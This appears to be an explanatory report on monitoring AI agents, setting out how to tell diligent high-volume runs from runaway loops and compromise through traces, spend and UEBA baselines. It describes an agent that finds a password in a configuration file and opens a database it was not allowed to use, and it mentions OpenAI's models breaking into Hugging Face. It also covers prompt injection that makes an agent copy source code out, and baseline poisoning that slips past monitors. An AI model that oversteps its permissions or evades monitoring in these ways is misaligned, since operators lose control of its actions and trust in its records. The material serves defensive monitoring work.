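# Telling diligent high-volume AI agent activity apart from runaway loops and compromise

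## Diligent work, runaway loops and compromise

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools repeatedly, choosing each step based on the results so far. Companies use agents to write software, search scientific databases and work on mathematics, and a busy agent can send thousands of requests in an hour. This traffic often comes from useful work, but an agent stuck in a loop or controlled by an intruder can produce the same kind. The people who run agents therefore monitor them, hoping to be alerted to the harmful cases without interrupting the useful ones.

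An agent asked to fix a failing software test might run the test, read the error message, edit a file and run the test again. Each request the agent makes to a program, service or database outside the model is a tool call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent reasons, calls tools, observes the results and updates its state until it completes the task or reaches a limit on turns, time, retries or money. A run is everything the agent and any sub-agents do for one assigned task, from start to stop. The trace is the ordered record of that run: the model calls, the tool calls, their results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

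### Four explanations for 400 test runs

Suppose the trace shows that the agent ran the same test 400 times in an afternoon. The test may be flaky, failing perhaps one time in fifty because two processes sometimes access the same file at once. The agent must run such a test hundreds of times to tell whether its fix worked, so a careful engineer would want all 400 runs. This is diligent activity, meaning heavy activity that serves the assigned task, stays within the agent's permissions and makes progress.

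Runaway is activity that continues or multiplies without useful progress and has no effective bound. In a runaway loop, the activity repeats. For example, an agent makes an edit, gets the same error back, undoes the edit and makes it again, with nothing in the software to stop it. An agent can also run away without ever repeating itself exactly, by starting sub-agents that each start more. Loops are common and often legitimate in agents, as Hou and colleagues point out, and the problem is the missing bound. In their example, from a project called Bisheng, a function calls the model. Whenever the reply contains a web search request, the function adds the reply to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer text. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool request. That may well happen after two rounds, but the function has no limit on calls or time that would force the cycle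 to end.

Compromise is activity steered by an outsider, through planted instructions (prompt injection) or stolen credentials. For example, a stranger may have hidden an instruction in a software package that the agent downloaded, so that between test runs the agent copies source code to an outside server. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that work inside a user's workspace, uses the term goal hijacking for a change in the agent's plan, actions or product that serves an adversary's objective instead of the authorized task. An intruder with stolen credentials can send requests under the agent's name even when the agent isn't running. A loop that somebody provoked on purpose belongs with compromise, even if it looks like an accidental runaway. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can cause such loops by writing documents, tickets or error reports that push an agent into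 repeating its calls.

Finally, the agent may have discovered that the test needs a database it has no right to open. It may then have searched for a password, found one in a configuration file, logged in, and run the test 400 times to confirm the result. This is out-of-scope activity, in which an authorized agent goes beyond its task or permissions without an outsider steering it.

That last case came from a gap between what the operator meant to allow and what the model selected as a sensible next step. Engineers usually look for a bug, such as a missing limit, or an outside attack, but here the tools ran as designed, the agent was making real progress on the test, and there was no intruder to lock out. Changing the password and storing the new one in the same file would leave the agent free to do the same thing again. Closing the gap takes narrower permissions, a clearer task or a model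 with different training.

Published taxonomies do not always separate these cases. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how agent systems fail in use, defines security anomalies as operations that violate security policies, access rules or identity constraints, and adds that hostile inputs may induce them. This definition covers both the planted instruction and the borrowed password. *Skynet* (2026), which proposes a detector that examines whole workflows, goes further and puts prompt injection and runaway retries under a single decision rule, because both depart from the regularities of benign runs. This seems defensible for raising an alarm but is less helpful for deciding what to do next. An operator who mistakes a compromise for a loop will restart the agent and leave the intruder's stolen key working. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking short-lived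 credentials after an alarm while preserving the session for investigation. This is sound advice against an intruder, but it is more than a stuck test run needs.

### What volume can and cannot show

Volume is the easiest property of a run to measure, but two large runs from September 2026 show that it does little to distinguish diligent work from runaway loops or compromise. In one, agents worked on the old question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reported that the group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 31,000 an hour, and produced about 130 billion output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model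 reads and writes).

Company representatives quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. That probably covers more than this one proof. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that $15 million is the public price of 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's released models, and 300 billion is the total for all the problems OpenAI tried. At the same price, the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

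The effort was also very uneven. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and solved that problem. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. In a log of request rates, these decisions would look like a jump in traffic from an unfamiliar model working on new instructions, and a hijacked account would look roughly the same. The evidence of diligence was the Euler solution partway through and the later proof, which GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

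The other run was a search for unknown enzymes by agents running Anthropic's model Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the search found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) cited Anthropic's preprint, which says the run took 949 agent sessions, 21.5 hours without human input and 215.6 million tokens. The agents started from one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports for people to read.

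The discovery came from a detour. By Constantin's account, an agent reading raw DNA beside an odd enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting it, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked the same, and searched the published research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. An agent that departs from the expected path may therefore be doing the most valuable work of the run, and a monitor that treats every departure as suspect would have flagged this one.

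Both runs count as diligent, yet the mathematics run used about 600 times as many tokens as the enzyme search. A limit high enough to allow the mathematics run would miss a runaway loop hundreds of times the size of the enzyme search. Both results also set off disputes over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether drafts typed into OpenAI's coding tool helped its model. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work, though it cannot rule out that de-identified usage data improved its models. In the enzyme case, an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both disputes concern where the ideas came from, and nobody in them suggests that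 the agents were stuck in a loop.

An agent can do harm even at a low call rate. A single tool call can send a password to a stranger's server. A loop that retries once a minute makes 60 calls an hour, which no sensible limit would catch. Over a month that adds up to about 43,000 calls, which may cost the agent's owner a good deal if every retry calls an expensive model.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. It proposes a system for controlling agents at run time and compares it, on paper, with eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues documented in *Agents of Chaos*. It rates the system's coverage as high for only two of them, resource exhaustion and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding), where a measure of instability in the agent's behavior should trip a kill switch. It rates coverage as partial for identity spoofing,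 disproportionate responses and obedience to people other than the agent's owner. These ratings are the designers' untested judgments of their own system, but they suggest that failures which strain resources are easier to catch.

An operator can ask five questions about any busy run. In the table, "varies" means the case alone does not determine the answer.

| Case | Is volume high? | Do steps repeat? | Is there progress? | Does the run touch new systems? | Did the operator authorize the action? |
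|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent activity | Yes | Varies | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| Runaway | Varies: high in a fast loop, low in a slow one | Varies: yes in a loop, less so when sub-agents multiply | No | Varies: usually not | Varies: usually yes, call by call |
| Compromise | Varies | Varies | Varies: toward the outsider's goal, sometimes on the task as well | Varies: often | No |
| Out-of-scope activity | Varies | Varies | Varies: often real progress on the task | Varies: often | No |

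Software can count calls, repeated steps and new systems without knowing the agent's task, but these counts vary within nearly every category in the table. The firm answers are in the progress and authorization columns, and nobody can fill those in without knowing the task. Even with those answers, compromise and out-of-scope activity look almost identical. An investigator has to tell them apart by finding out who chose the goal, which usually means searching the trace for the point where a new instruction came in.

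### Who can see what

Only someone who holds the trace can do that search. The operator, the person or company that assigns the task and runs the agent, is best placed to do it because it set the permissions, knows that the test is flaky and can read the whole run. But even the operator depends on records that have not been falsified. *Skynet* assumes that an adversary cannot forge agent identities or tamper with the measurements.

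The model provider receives prompts and returns outputs. An agent usually includes the result of each tool call in its next prompt, so the provider can often reconstruct much of what happened. The provider does not know what the operator privately allowed, and it does not see tool calls made outside the model's conversation.

A service that an agent calls receives only the agent's requests. If the agent downloads a package before each of its 400 tests, the package's host gets 400 downloads from one account and cannot tell whether an engineer would approve. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in this position when OpenAI's models broke into it in 2026. The service does know who may do what on its own systems, and its log can also expose a stolen key. If the log shows a request under the agent's name that is missing from the operator's trace, the request probably came from somebody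 else.

How much each party can see depends on how the operator set up the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect AI systems that have escaped control, distinguishes agents reached through a web page, agents that call a model through an API, agents on self-hosted models and agents built into a business platform. Each kind leaves different traces, which the study sorts into closed, semi-open and open-source signals. When a model is self-hosted, no outside provider receives the prompts. In the Navier–Stokes and enzyme runs, OpenAI and Anthropic were both operator and provider, and OpenAI monitored and isolated its agents throughout. An ordinary customer running agents on a rented model has less information.

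### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Any monitor will miss some harmful runs and flag some harmless ones. Suppose an operator has 200 runs in a week, 5 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 10 runs, 4 of them harmful. Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 4 out of 5, with one missed. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 6 out of 195, or about 3%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, here 4 out of 10. Precision will matter most to the operator's staff, because six of their ten investigations will find nothing harmful, even though the monitor correctly left 97% of the harmless runs unflagged.

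A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Hou and colleagues built a program that searches agents' source code for loops without an effective bound. It scanned 6,549 code repositories and reported 74 suspected failures, of which the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, a precision of 91.9%. That figure doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't count the unbounded loops the program missed.

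Some monitors score periods of time instead of whole runs, so their false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods that trigger an alert. Even a low hourly rate can make at least one false alarm likely during a long run. For example, a monitor that scores each hour of an 88-hour proof has 88 chances to raise a false alarm.

Detection delay is the time from the start of harmful activity to the alert. If the test-fixing agent begins to loop at 2:00 and the alert arrives at 2:40, the delay is 40 minutes. For one agent, that may cost very little. But a group of agents that used tokens at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run and achieved nothing would waste about $74,000 an hour at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. In a compromise, the first minute can matter more than the next hour, because once a password has been stolen, anyone responding to the alert can only limit what the thief does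 with it.

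## What agent logs record and how normal activity varies

Monitors calculate most of their measurements from the trace. The trace below is invented. In it, an engineer named Maria has given the agent another flaky test that fails about half the time. Each line pairs a tool call with the model call that produced it, and the last column gives the model call's token count.

| Line | Time | Agent | Tool call | Result | Tokens |
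|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:00 | main | run the test | test fails | 8,000 |
| 2 | 14:00:20 | main | read cache.py | file contents | 9,000 |
| 3 | 14:00:40 | main | start sub-agent A | A starts | 10,000 |
| 4 | 14:00:50 | A | search issue tracker for "file locked" | timeout | 3,000 |
| 5 | 14:00:55 | A | search issue tracker for "file locked" | two old reports | 3,000 |
| 6 | 14:02:00 | main | edit cache.py | file saved | 12,000 |
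| 7 | 14:02:10 | main | run the test | test passes | 13,000 |
| 8 | 14:02:20 | main | run the test | test passes | 13,000 |
| 9 | 14:02:30 | main | run the test | test fails | 14,000 |
| 10 | 14:05:00 | main | download a file-locking package | package arrives | 15,000 |

These ten lines are enough to calculate eight signals.

| Signal | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | Tool calls divided by elapsed time | 10 calls in 5 minutes, or 2 a minute |
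| Tokens and spend | Tokens of each type, multiplied by the price of that type | 100,000 tokens, about 9 cents |
| Run length | Latest time minus start time | 5 minutes so far |
| Sub-agents | Distinct agents other than the main one | 1 |
| Share of repeated calls | Calls whose tool and arguments match an earlier call, divided by all calls | 4 of 10 (lines 5, 7, 8 and 9) |
| Error rate | Calls that fail, divided by all calls | 1 of 10 (line 4) |
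| New systems | Systems in this run that earlier runs never touched | 1 (the package host) |
| Evidence of progress | Change in some measure of the task itself | Test passes went from 0 of 1 to 2 of 3 |

Several of these values depend on choices the monitor's developer made. Line 7 repeats line 1 exactly, but the agent edited the code in between, so rerunning the test was the obvious next step. A monitor that counts only repeats with no change in between would find 3 of 10. The error rate could also be 3 of 10. In lines 1 and 9 the tool worked properly and reported a failed test, but many logging programs record any failing test as an error.

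Spend can vary even when the work is the same, because providers charge different prices for different tokens. An agent resends its conversation with every model call, and providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed and stored (cached input). Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens, of which 82,000 are cached input at $0.30 per million, 17,000 are fresh input at $3 and 1,000 are output at $15. The bill is 9 cents. Without the cache it would be 31 cents, so the same work costs more if the agent pauses long enough for the stored text to expire. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cached input was the largest part of the cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding work, despite its low price.

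When a test fails intermittently, a pass is weak evidence of progress. A test that fails half the time has an even chance of passing at least two of three runs, even if the edit did not help. The agent therefore needs more runs, which also raise its share of repeated calls.

### Tying calls to a run

The trace has an agent column only because the operator's software wrote it. The issue tracker keeps its own log, which may list A's two searches within five seconds under Maria's name, because agents often act with a user's access token, a string that stands in for a password. Other companies give their agents a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If 40 agents share one account, a single looping agent may add only a few percent to its traffic.

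When every sub-agent has its own identity, alerts based on calls per identity can miss a task's total volume. If a service's alert threshold is 100 calls an hour per identity, fifty sub-agents making 40 calls an hour each will send 2,000 calls an hour for one task without triggering it. Many of them will also finish within minutes, so the service will have no history to compare them against.

The operator's software can attach the same run identifier to every call in a run, including those of sub-agents, so that a monitor can combine the 50 streams and find the 2,000 calls. The identifier doesn't show whether anybody approved the calls, so the operator also needs a delegation record, which lists who gave the work to whom, with what permissions and until when. In the example, the record would show that Maria started the main agent, that the main agent started A at 14:00:40, and that A may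 search the tracker until 14:15 but may not edit it. If A then tried to delete a ticket, that one call would be enough to raise an alarm.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a token name both a user and the agent acting for them, and list earlier agents in the chain. An intruder who steals the token can make calls under the same names, so the record shows whose authority a call used but not who sent it.

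Model providers often have neither record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably link separate requests to its public API into sessions, so it analyzed customers' tool calls one at a time and followed whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. *SMetric* (2026) describes the same problem in a commercial coding-agent product, where requests carried no session identifier and the researchers had to reconstruct offline which ones belonged together. Offline reconstruction works for research, but an operator trying to stop a loop needs to link requests while the loop is still running.

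OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that give such records common field names. The late-2025 version, still marked as under development, defines a timed record called a span for each model call, tool execution and agent invocation. A span can hold the model's name, the input and output token counts, the tool's name, identifiers for the agent and the conversation, and the type of any error. Each span also carries a shared trace identifier and a pointer to the span that started it. An operator can use these to rebuild the path from Maria's request to A's searches if every program along the way passes the trace identifier on.

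Those fields cover call rate, tokens, run length, sub-agents and error rate. Repeated calls are harder to identify because the conventions leave out prompts, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator turns them on. They are off by default because they may contain private data. Without the arguments, an agent that reads ten different files looks the same as one that reads a single file ten times. The conventions also had no standard field for the permission behind a call or for progress on the task, so an operator who wants either must add it.

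### The same task can cost twice as much the next time

Even with a complete log, an operator needs to know how much these signals vary when nothing is wrong. Two attempts at the same task rarely involve the same amount of work, because a model picks its words partly at random and one different choice early on can change everything after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that, across attempts at the same reported problem, may inspect different files, write different tests or design a different fix.

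Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 real software problems four times. On average, the attempt that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and the largest ratio was 30. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found a typical ratio of about 2.5. Some of the difference may be because ten attempts are more likely than four to include an extreme one. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread with the newer GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks it used. A run that uses twice as many tokens as the last one is therefore weak evidence of trouble.

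How many tokens a task should use is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts were not much better. They were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect.

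*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a single eleven-cent trial run of a new coding task predicted the cost of later runs to within about 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run. This should suit recurring tasks better than one-off work. The same study found that replacing a full specification with a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%, so a hurried request from Maria could make her agent noticeably busier.

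Expensive runs can also look like loops. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the more expensive attempts at a problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next, then leveled off. But repetition was also common in successful work. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, around half of the file actions by the more expensive models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeats on the same file. A share of repeated calls that would be concerning for GPT-5 may therefore be normal for Kimi-K2.

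### Long turns and heavy tails

Anthropic's study is the best public source on how long agents work without interruption. It measured turns in Claude Code, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used OpenTelemetry data from Claude Code, similarly defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. A run may contain many turns, so it can last much longer than any of them.

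The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, or about 60 times the median. By comparison, a man taller than 999 in 1,000 others is only about 12% taller than the median man.

Turn lengths have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential curve, which describes waiting times when an event is equally likely to happen at any moment. With a median of 45 seconds, an exponential curve would put the 99.9th percentile at about seven and a half minutes, but the actual figure was six times that.

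Engineers often summarize data with the mean and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean. They might then set an alert at three standard deviations above the mean. If the data follow a bell curve, the alert flags about one harmless case in 740.

Suppose the logarithms of turn lengths follow a bell curve, a common model for heavy-tailed data. A median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes then imply a mean of 108 seconds and a standard deviation of 237 seconds. The mean and standard deviation don't describe the typical turn, because one standard deviation below the mean is a negative length of time. The alert would go off at about 13.6 minutes, and roughly one harmless turn in 70 would trigger it, more than ten times as many as the engineer expected.

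The same rule can also miss a runaway loop. Suppose 99 past runs cost $1 each and one cost $301. The mean is $4 and the standard deviation is about $30, which puts the alert at $94. A loop that costs $90, or 90 times the usual amount, would not trigger the alert because one old run raised the threshold. If that old run was a loop that nobody labeled, the threshold counts a runaway as normal activity. Anthropic's data probably contain some such loops, since 17% of the sampled interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive.

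Spending has a heavy tail too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the median member of the company's research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, while the 90th percentile was above $7,000. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a 90th percentile near $2,000. Some of the heaviest users reach their totals by running many agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that employees at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents working around the clock. If all those agents used one person's token, that person would appear active at all hours in the logs of the services they called.

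### Bursts and pauses

The invented trace averaged two calls a minute, but no stretch of it looked like that. Five calls came in the first minute and four in the third, and the second, fourth and fifth minutes had none. Activity is bursty when calls cluster together with long gaps between the clusters. The physicists Goh and Barabási proposed a simple measure of it in 2008:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

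Here μ is the mean gap between calls and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 when every gap is the same, 0 when calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, and close to 1 when they come in extreme bursts. The nine gaps in the trace have a mean of 33 seconds and a standard deviation of 45 seconds, so B is about 0.15, which is mildly bursty.

Two agents can each make 60 calls an hour with very different timing. One sends a call every second for a minute and then waits for its user until the next hour, which gives a B of about 0.77. The other retries a failed request once a minute, which gives a B of −1. An hourly count doesn't distinguish them, and a limit on calls per minute would stop the first agent rather than the one stuck retrying. But regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Automated health checks on computer systems also run on a schedule, and Anthropic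 found a cluster of them in the agent activity on its API.

Many earlier measurements of burstiness are a poor guide to agents. *TraceLab* (2026) points out that the best-known production traces contain mostly chat, API and code-completion traffic. They don't show the pattern of a coding agent's work, in which each tool result quickly triggers another model call, with longer gaps while a person reads or thinks.

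*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of production activity from three agent applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent and 141,376 of an agent that answers questions by searching. Sessions spent far more time idle than working. Measuring run length from the first call to the last therefore counts a lot of waiting as work, and a call rate averaged over that period will be far below the rate during a burst. Different sessions also often sent the same tool requests. If a service can identify only a shared account, many users asking the same thing can look like one agent repeating itself.

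Cost also varies from step to step. In one run that Bai and colleagues followed step by step, the cost of resending old text rose smoothly, but the total spiked whenever the agent read new files, ran tests or wrote a summary. Such short spikes and the pauses between them affect how quickly a monitor can recognize a real runaway loop.

### Normal use keeps changing

All these figures change over time. At OpenAI, median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, and in the legal department it was 13 times higher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, four times the $600 a day from mid-August.

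In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson estimated the growth rate by fitting a curve to the company's figures. At that pace, use on an ordinary day is about 2.4 times the average of the previous 90 days. Few other companies are likely to see agent use grow this fast, since OpenAI's researchers work on AI and have early access to new models. But a company that has just given agents to a new department could see a similar rise for a few months.

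Changing the model alone can sharply change token use. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. There was a gap even on problems that every model solved, so it came from how the models work, not from harder problems. An operator who switches from GPT-5 to one of the others will probably see token counts jump on the first day.

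The effect of a release is harder to isolate in the field. Willison noticed that spending by OpenAI's researchers climbed steeply from late July 2026 and guessed that they had gained access to a new model. In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly across releases through early January 2026, which it took as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. The longest turns shortened somewhat from mid-January. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, reads the chart as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own explanation for the dip was that the number of users had doubled by mid-February and that people had come back from the holidays with narrower work tasks. These changes all came within a few weeks, and even Anthropic, which had the full session records, could only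 guess how much each contributed.

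## Behavioral baselines and UEBA

A limit of 500 calls an hour might be too high for an agent that summarizes support tickets and too low for one that tests software. Security teams have long had the same problem with people, since a download that is routine for a database administrator would be alarming from a receptionist. They usually build a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for each account, and look for departures from it. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software does this for people, accounts and machines, and several vendors now sell versions for AI agents.

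### From log entry to alert

UEBA software first collects events such as sign-ins, file reads and tool calls. It then matches each event to an entity, meaning the person, account, machine or agent whose behavior it will score. If several agents share a service account, the profile will combine their behavior.

Next, the software builds a profile of the entity over a time window, whose length depends on what behavior it is checking for. Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring product, looks back 180 days to decide whether a user is opening a resource for the first time, 10 days to decide whether the user rarely opens it, and 7 days to spot a burst of similar operations. A long window gives steadier estimates but takes longer to reflect a real change.

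The software compares new activity with this profile and often with the entity's peers. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel ranks a user's peers by security groups, mailing lists and other factors, gives small groups more weight, and stores the top 20. A coding agent's peers might be other agents with the same model, role and permissions.

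For a quantity such as calls per hour, the simplest comparison is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the new value and the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ the mean of past values and σ their standard deviation. Many systems replace the plain mean with an exponentially weighted average, which follows recent behavior without storing the whole history:

m_new = α·x + (1 − α)·m_old

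The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest value. With hourly values and α = 0.1, an hour's influence halves about every six and a half hours.

A z-score doesn't suit events that either happen or don't, such as a call to an unfamiliar system. For those, a rarity score measures how surprising the event is:

R = log₂((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of calls the agent has already made, and n is the number of those that went to this system. Suppose an agent has made 50,000 calls, 20,000 of them to its test runner. Another call to the test runner scores 1.3, and a first call to a package host scores 15.6.

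The last step is to add the scores into a risk total for the entity and raise an alert when the total is high enough. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared many detection methods on a simulated company and used two formulas for this step:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

r_new = 1 − (1 − r_old)(1 − w)

Here s is a signal's score between 0 and 1, and f is how many times a day the rule behind it fires. The weight w is small for rules that fire often. The total r rises toward 1 as signals accumulate and halves every six hours. An alert requires a total of 0.7, plus either two signals that support each other or one with a weight of 0.5. Commercial products use similar totals. Splunk adds findings to an entity risk score, and its customers can adjust thresholds or exclude behavior they know to be safe.

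### From 200 calls an hour to 3,000

Suppose Maria's test-fixing agent has averaged 200 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. On Monday she asks it to check every flaky test in the company's code, and in the next hour it makes 3,000 calls. All figures in this example are invented.

| Comparison | Mean calls per hour | Standard deviation | z-score of 3,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past month | 200 | 100 | 28 |
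| Twenty other coding agents at the company | 900 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Earlier company-wide test checks by any agent | 2,600 | 400 | 1.0 |

With an alert threshold of three standard deviations, only the first comparison triggers an alert. Allowing for the heavy tail, by assuming that the logarithms of the agent's past hourly counts are normally distributed, lowers the first score from 28 to about 6, which is still twice the threshold. The choice of comparison matters much more here than the choice of statistic.

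The peer score is low mainly because the peers differ so much from one another. Any agent in that group could reach 3,900 calls an hour before the alert went off. The comparison with earlier test checks is tighter, but it has a more basic weakness, which is that the agent's score would still be 1.0 if it had got stuck and made 3,000 useless calls.

Dividing the calls by the work completed helps with that. Suppose earlier checks averaged 50 calls per finished test, with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent finished 58 tests in the hour, it used about 52 calls per test, for a score of 0.2. If it finished 5, it used 600 calls per test, for a score of 55. This works only if the operator has a count of finished tests that a confused agent can't inflate.

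Maria's request could also trigger an alert through the combined risk score. Suppose the jump in volume scores 0.9, and its rule fires five times a day, which gives it a weight of 0.6. The agent also contacts a package host for the first time, which scores 0.6. The rule for that signal fires once a day, which gives it a weight of about 0.55. Canale's second formula combines the two signals into a risk of 0.82, enough for an alert. Both signals have the same innocent cause, but the formula treats them as independent evidence.

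The weights also depend on what other agents are doing. If many agents received larger tasks that week and the volume rule fired 90 times a day, that rule's weight would fall to 0.09 and the combined risk to 0.59. Maria's agent would no longer trigger an alert, and neither would a hijacked agent with the same two signals.

### Where baselines fail

A new agent has no history from which to build a baseline. Microsoft gives a typical training period of 7 to 21 days for Sentinel's customizable anomaly rules, but a sub-agent may exist for only ten minutes. Exabeam's *AI Agents Are the New Detection Problem Nobody Designed For* recommends watching for first-time behavior while baselines are still forming, but nearly everything an agent does on its first day is new. The rarity formula partly allows for this by scoring a first call to a package host at only 3.5 when the agent has made just ten earlier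 calls. These low scores also make a stolen credential on a new account easier to miss.

An operator can build a baseline before deployment by running the agent on test tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes repeated runs for each class of scenario, to measure how much behavior varies when nothing is wrong. This is sensible, but a few runs don't measure variation well. After ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, even if the agent's activity follows a bell curve, which it usually doesn't.

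Drift is a lasting change in normal behavior, for example after the operator installs a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions. A fixed baseline will then produce false alarms until somebody resets it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors of an agent's behavior detected goal drift, safety violations, trust shocks and cost spikes faster than static thresholds did. Faster detection is useful, but the operator still has to find out whether a change was intended.

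An adaptive baseline can also stop flagging a problem almost at once. Suppose the monitor uses the weighted average above with α = 0.1 and updates the standard deviation in the same way. In the first hour at 3,000 calls, Maria's agent scores 28. The update then moves the mean to 480 and the standard deviation to about 845, so the second hour scores 2.98, just below the alert threshold. By the end of a day at that rate, the mean is close to 2,800. A stuck agent with the same call pattern would also trigger only one alert, even if nobody looked into it.

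The baseline may be wrong from the start if the agent was already looping or compromised during the learning period. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which proposes using language models to examine security logs, describes a related problem with Wazuh and OpenSearch, two widely used monitoring tools. Their statistical baselines catch abrupt changes but may become less sensitive to odd behavior that persists, because it becomes part of the baseline.

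An intruder can exploit this, a technique known as baseline poisoning. Raising the agent's traffic by 2% every hour would take it from 200 calls an hour to 3,000 in under six days. No hour would be more than about 20% above the weighted average, well within the agent's usual variation.

Finally, unfamiliar behavior may be what the operator wants, as it was in Anthropic's enzyme search. Maria's agent contacts new systems because she gave it a wider task. Adding more history to the baseline won't account for these contacts, because that history covers the old work.

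### Unusual activity and malicious activity

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained much of this problem in their paper on network intrusion detection, *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded at filtering spam and recommending products, yet hardly anyone relied on it to find intruders in working networks.

Sommer and Paxson start from the observation that learning algorithms are good at recognizing things that resemble their training examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. This assumes a closed world, where the training data covers every kind of normal activity, but real networks keep producing harmless activity that nobody has seen before. An analyst still has to work out whether the unusual activity the detector finds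 is an attack. Sommer and Paxson call this distance between finding something unusual and knowing whether it is an attack the semantic gap.

Two other features of security make the gap harmful. A bad book recommendation does a shopper no harm, while a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic is also far more varied than people expect, even in basic measures such as volume. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers who use anomaly detection to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to understand why their detector flags what it does.

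The argument is stronger for agents, whose activity varies widely even between attempts at the same problem. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* still favored anomaly detection as the best available way to find previously unseen AI threats. But the study also reports that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity and that human-written signatures for known threats have historically worked better.

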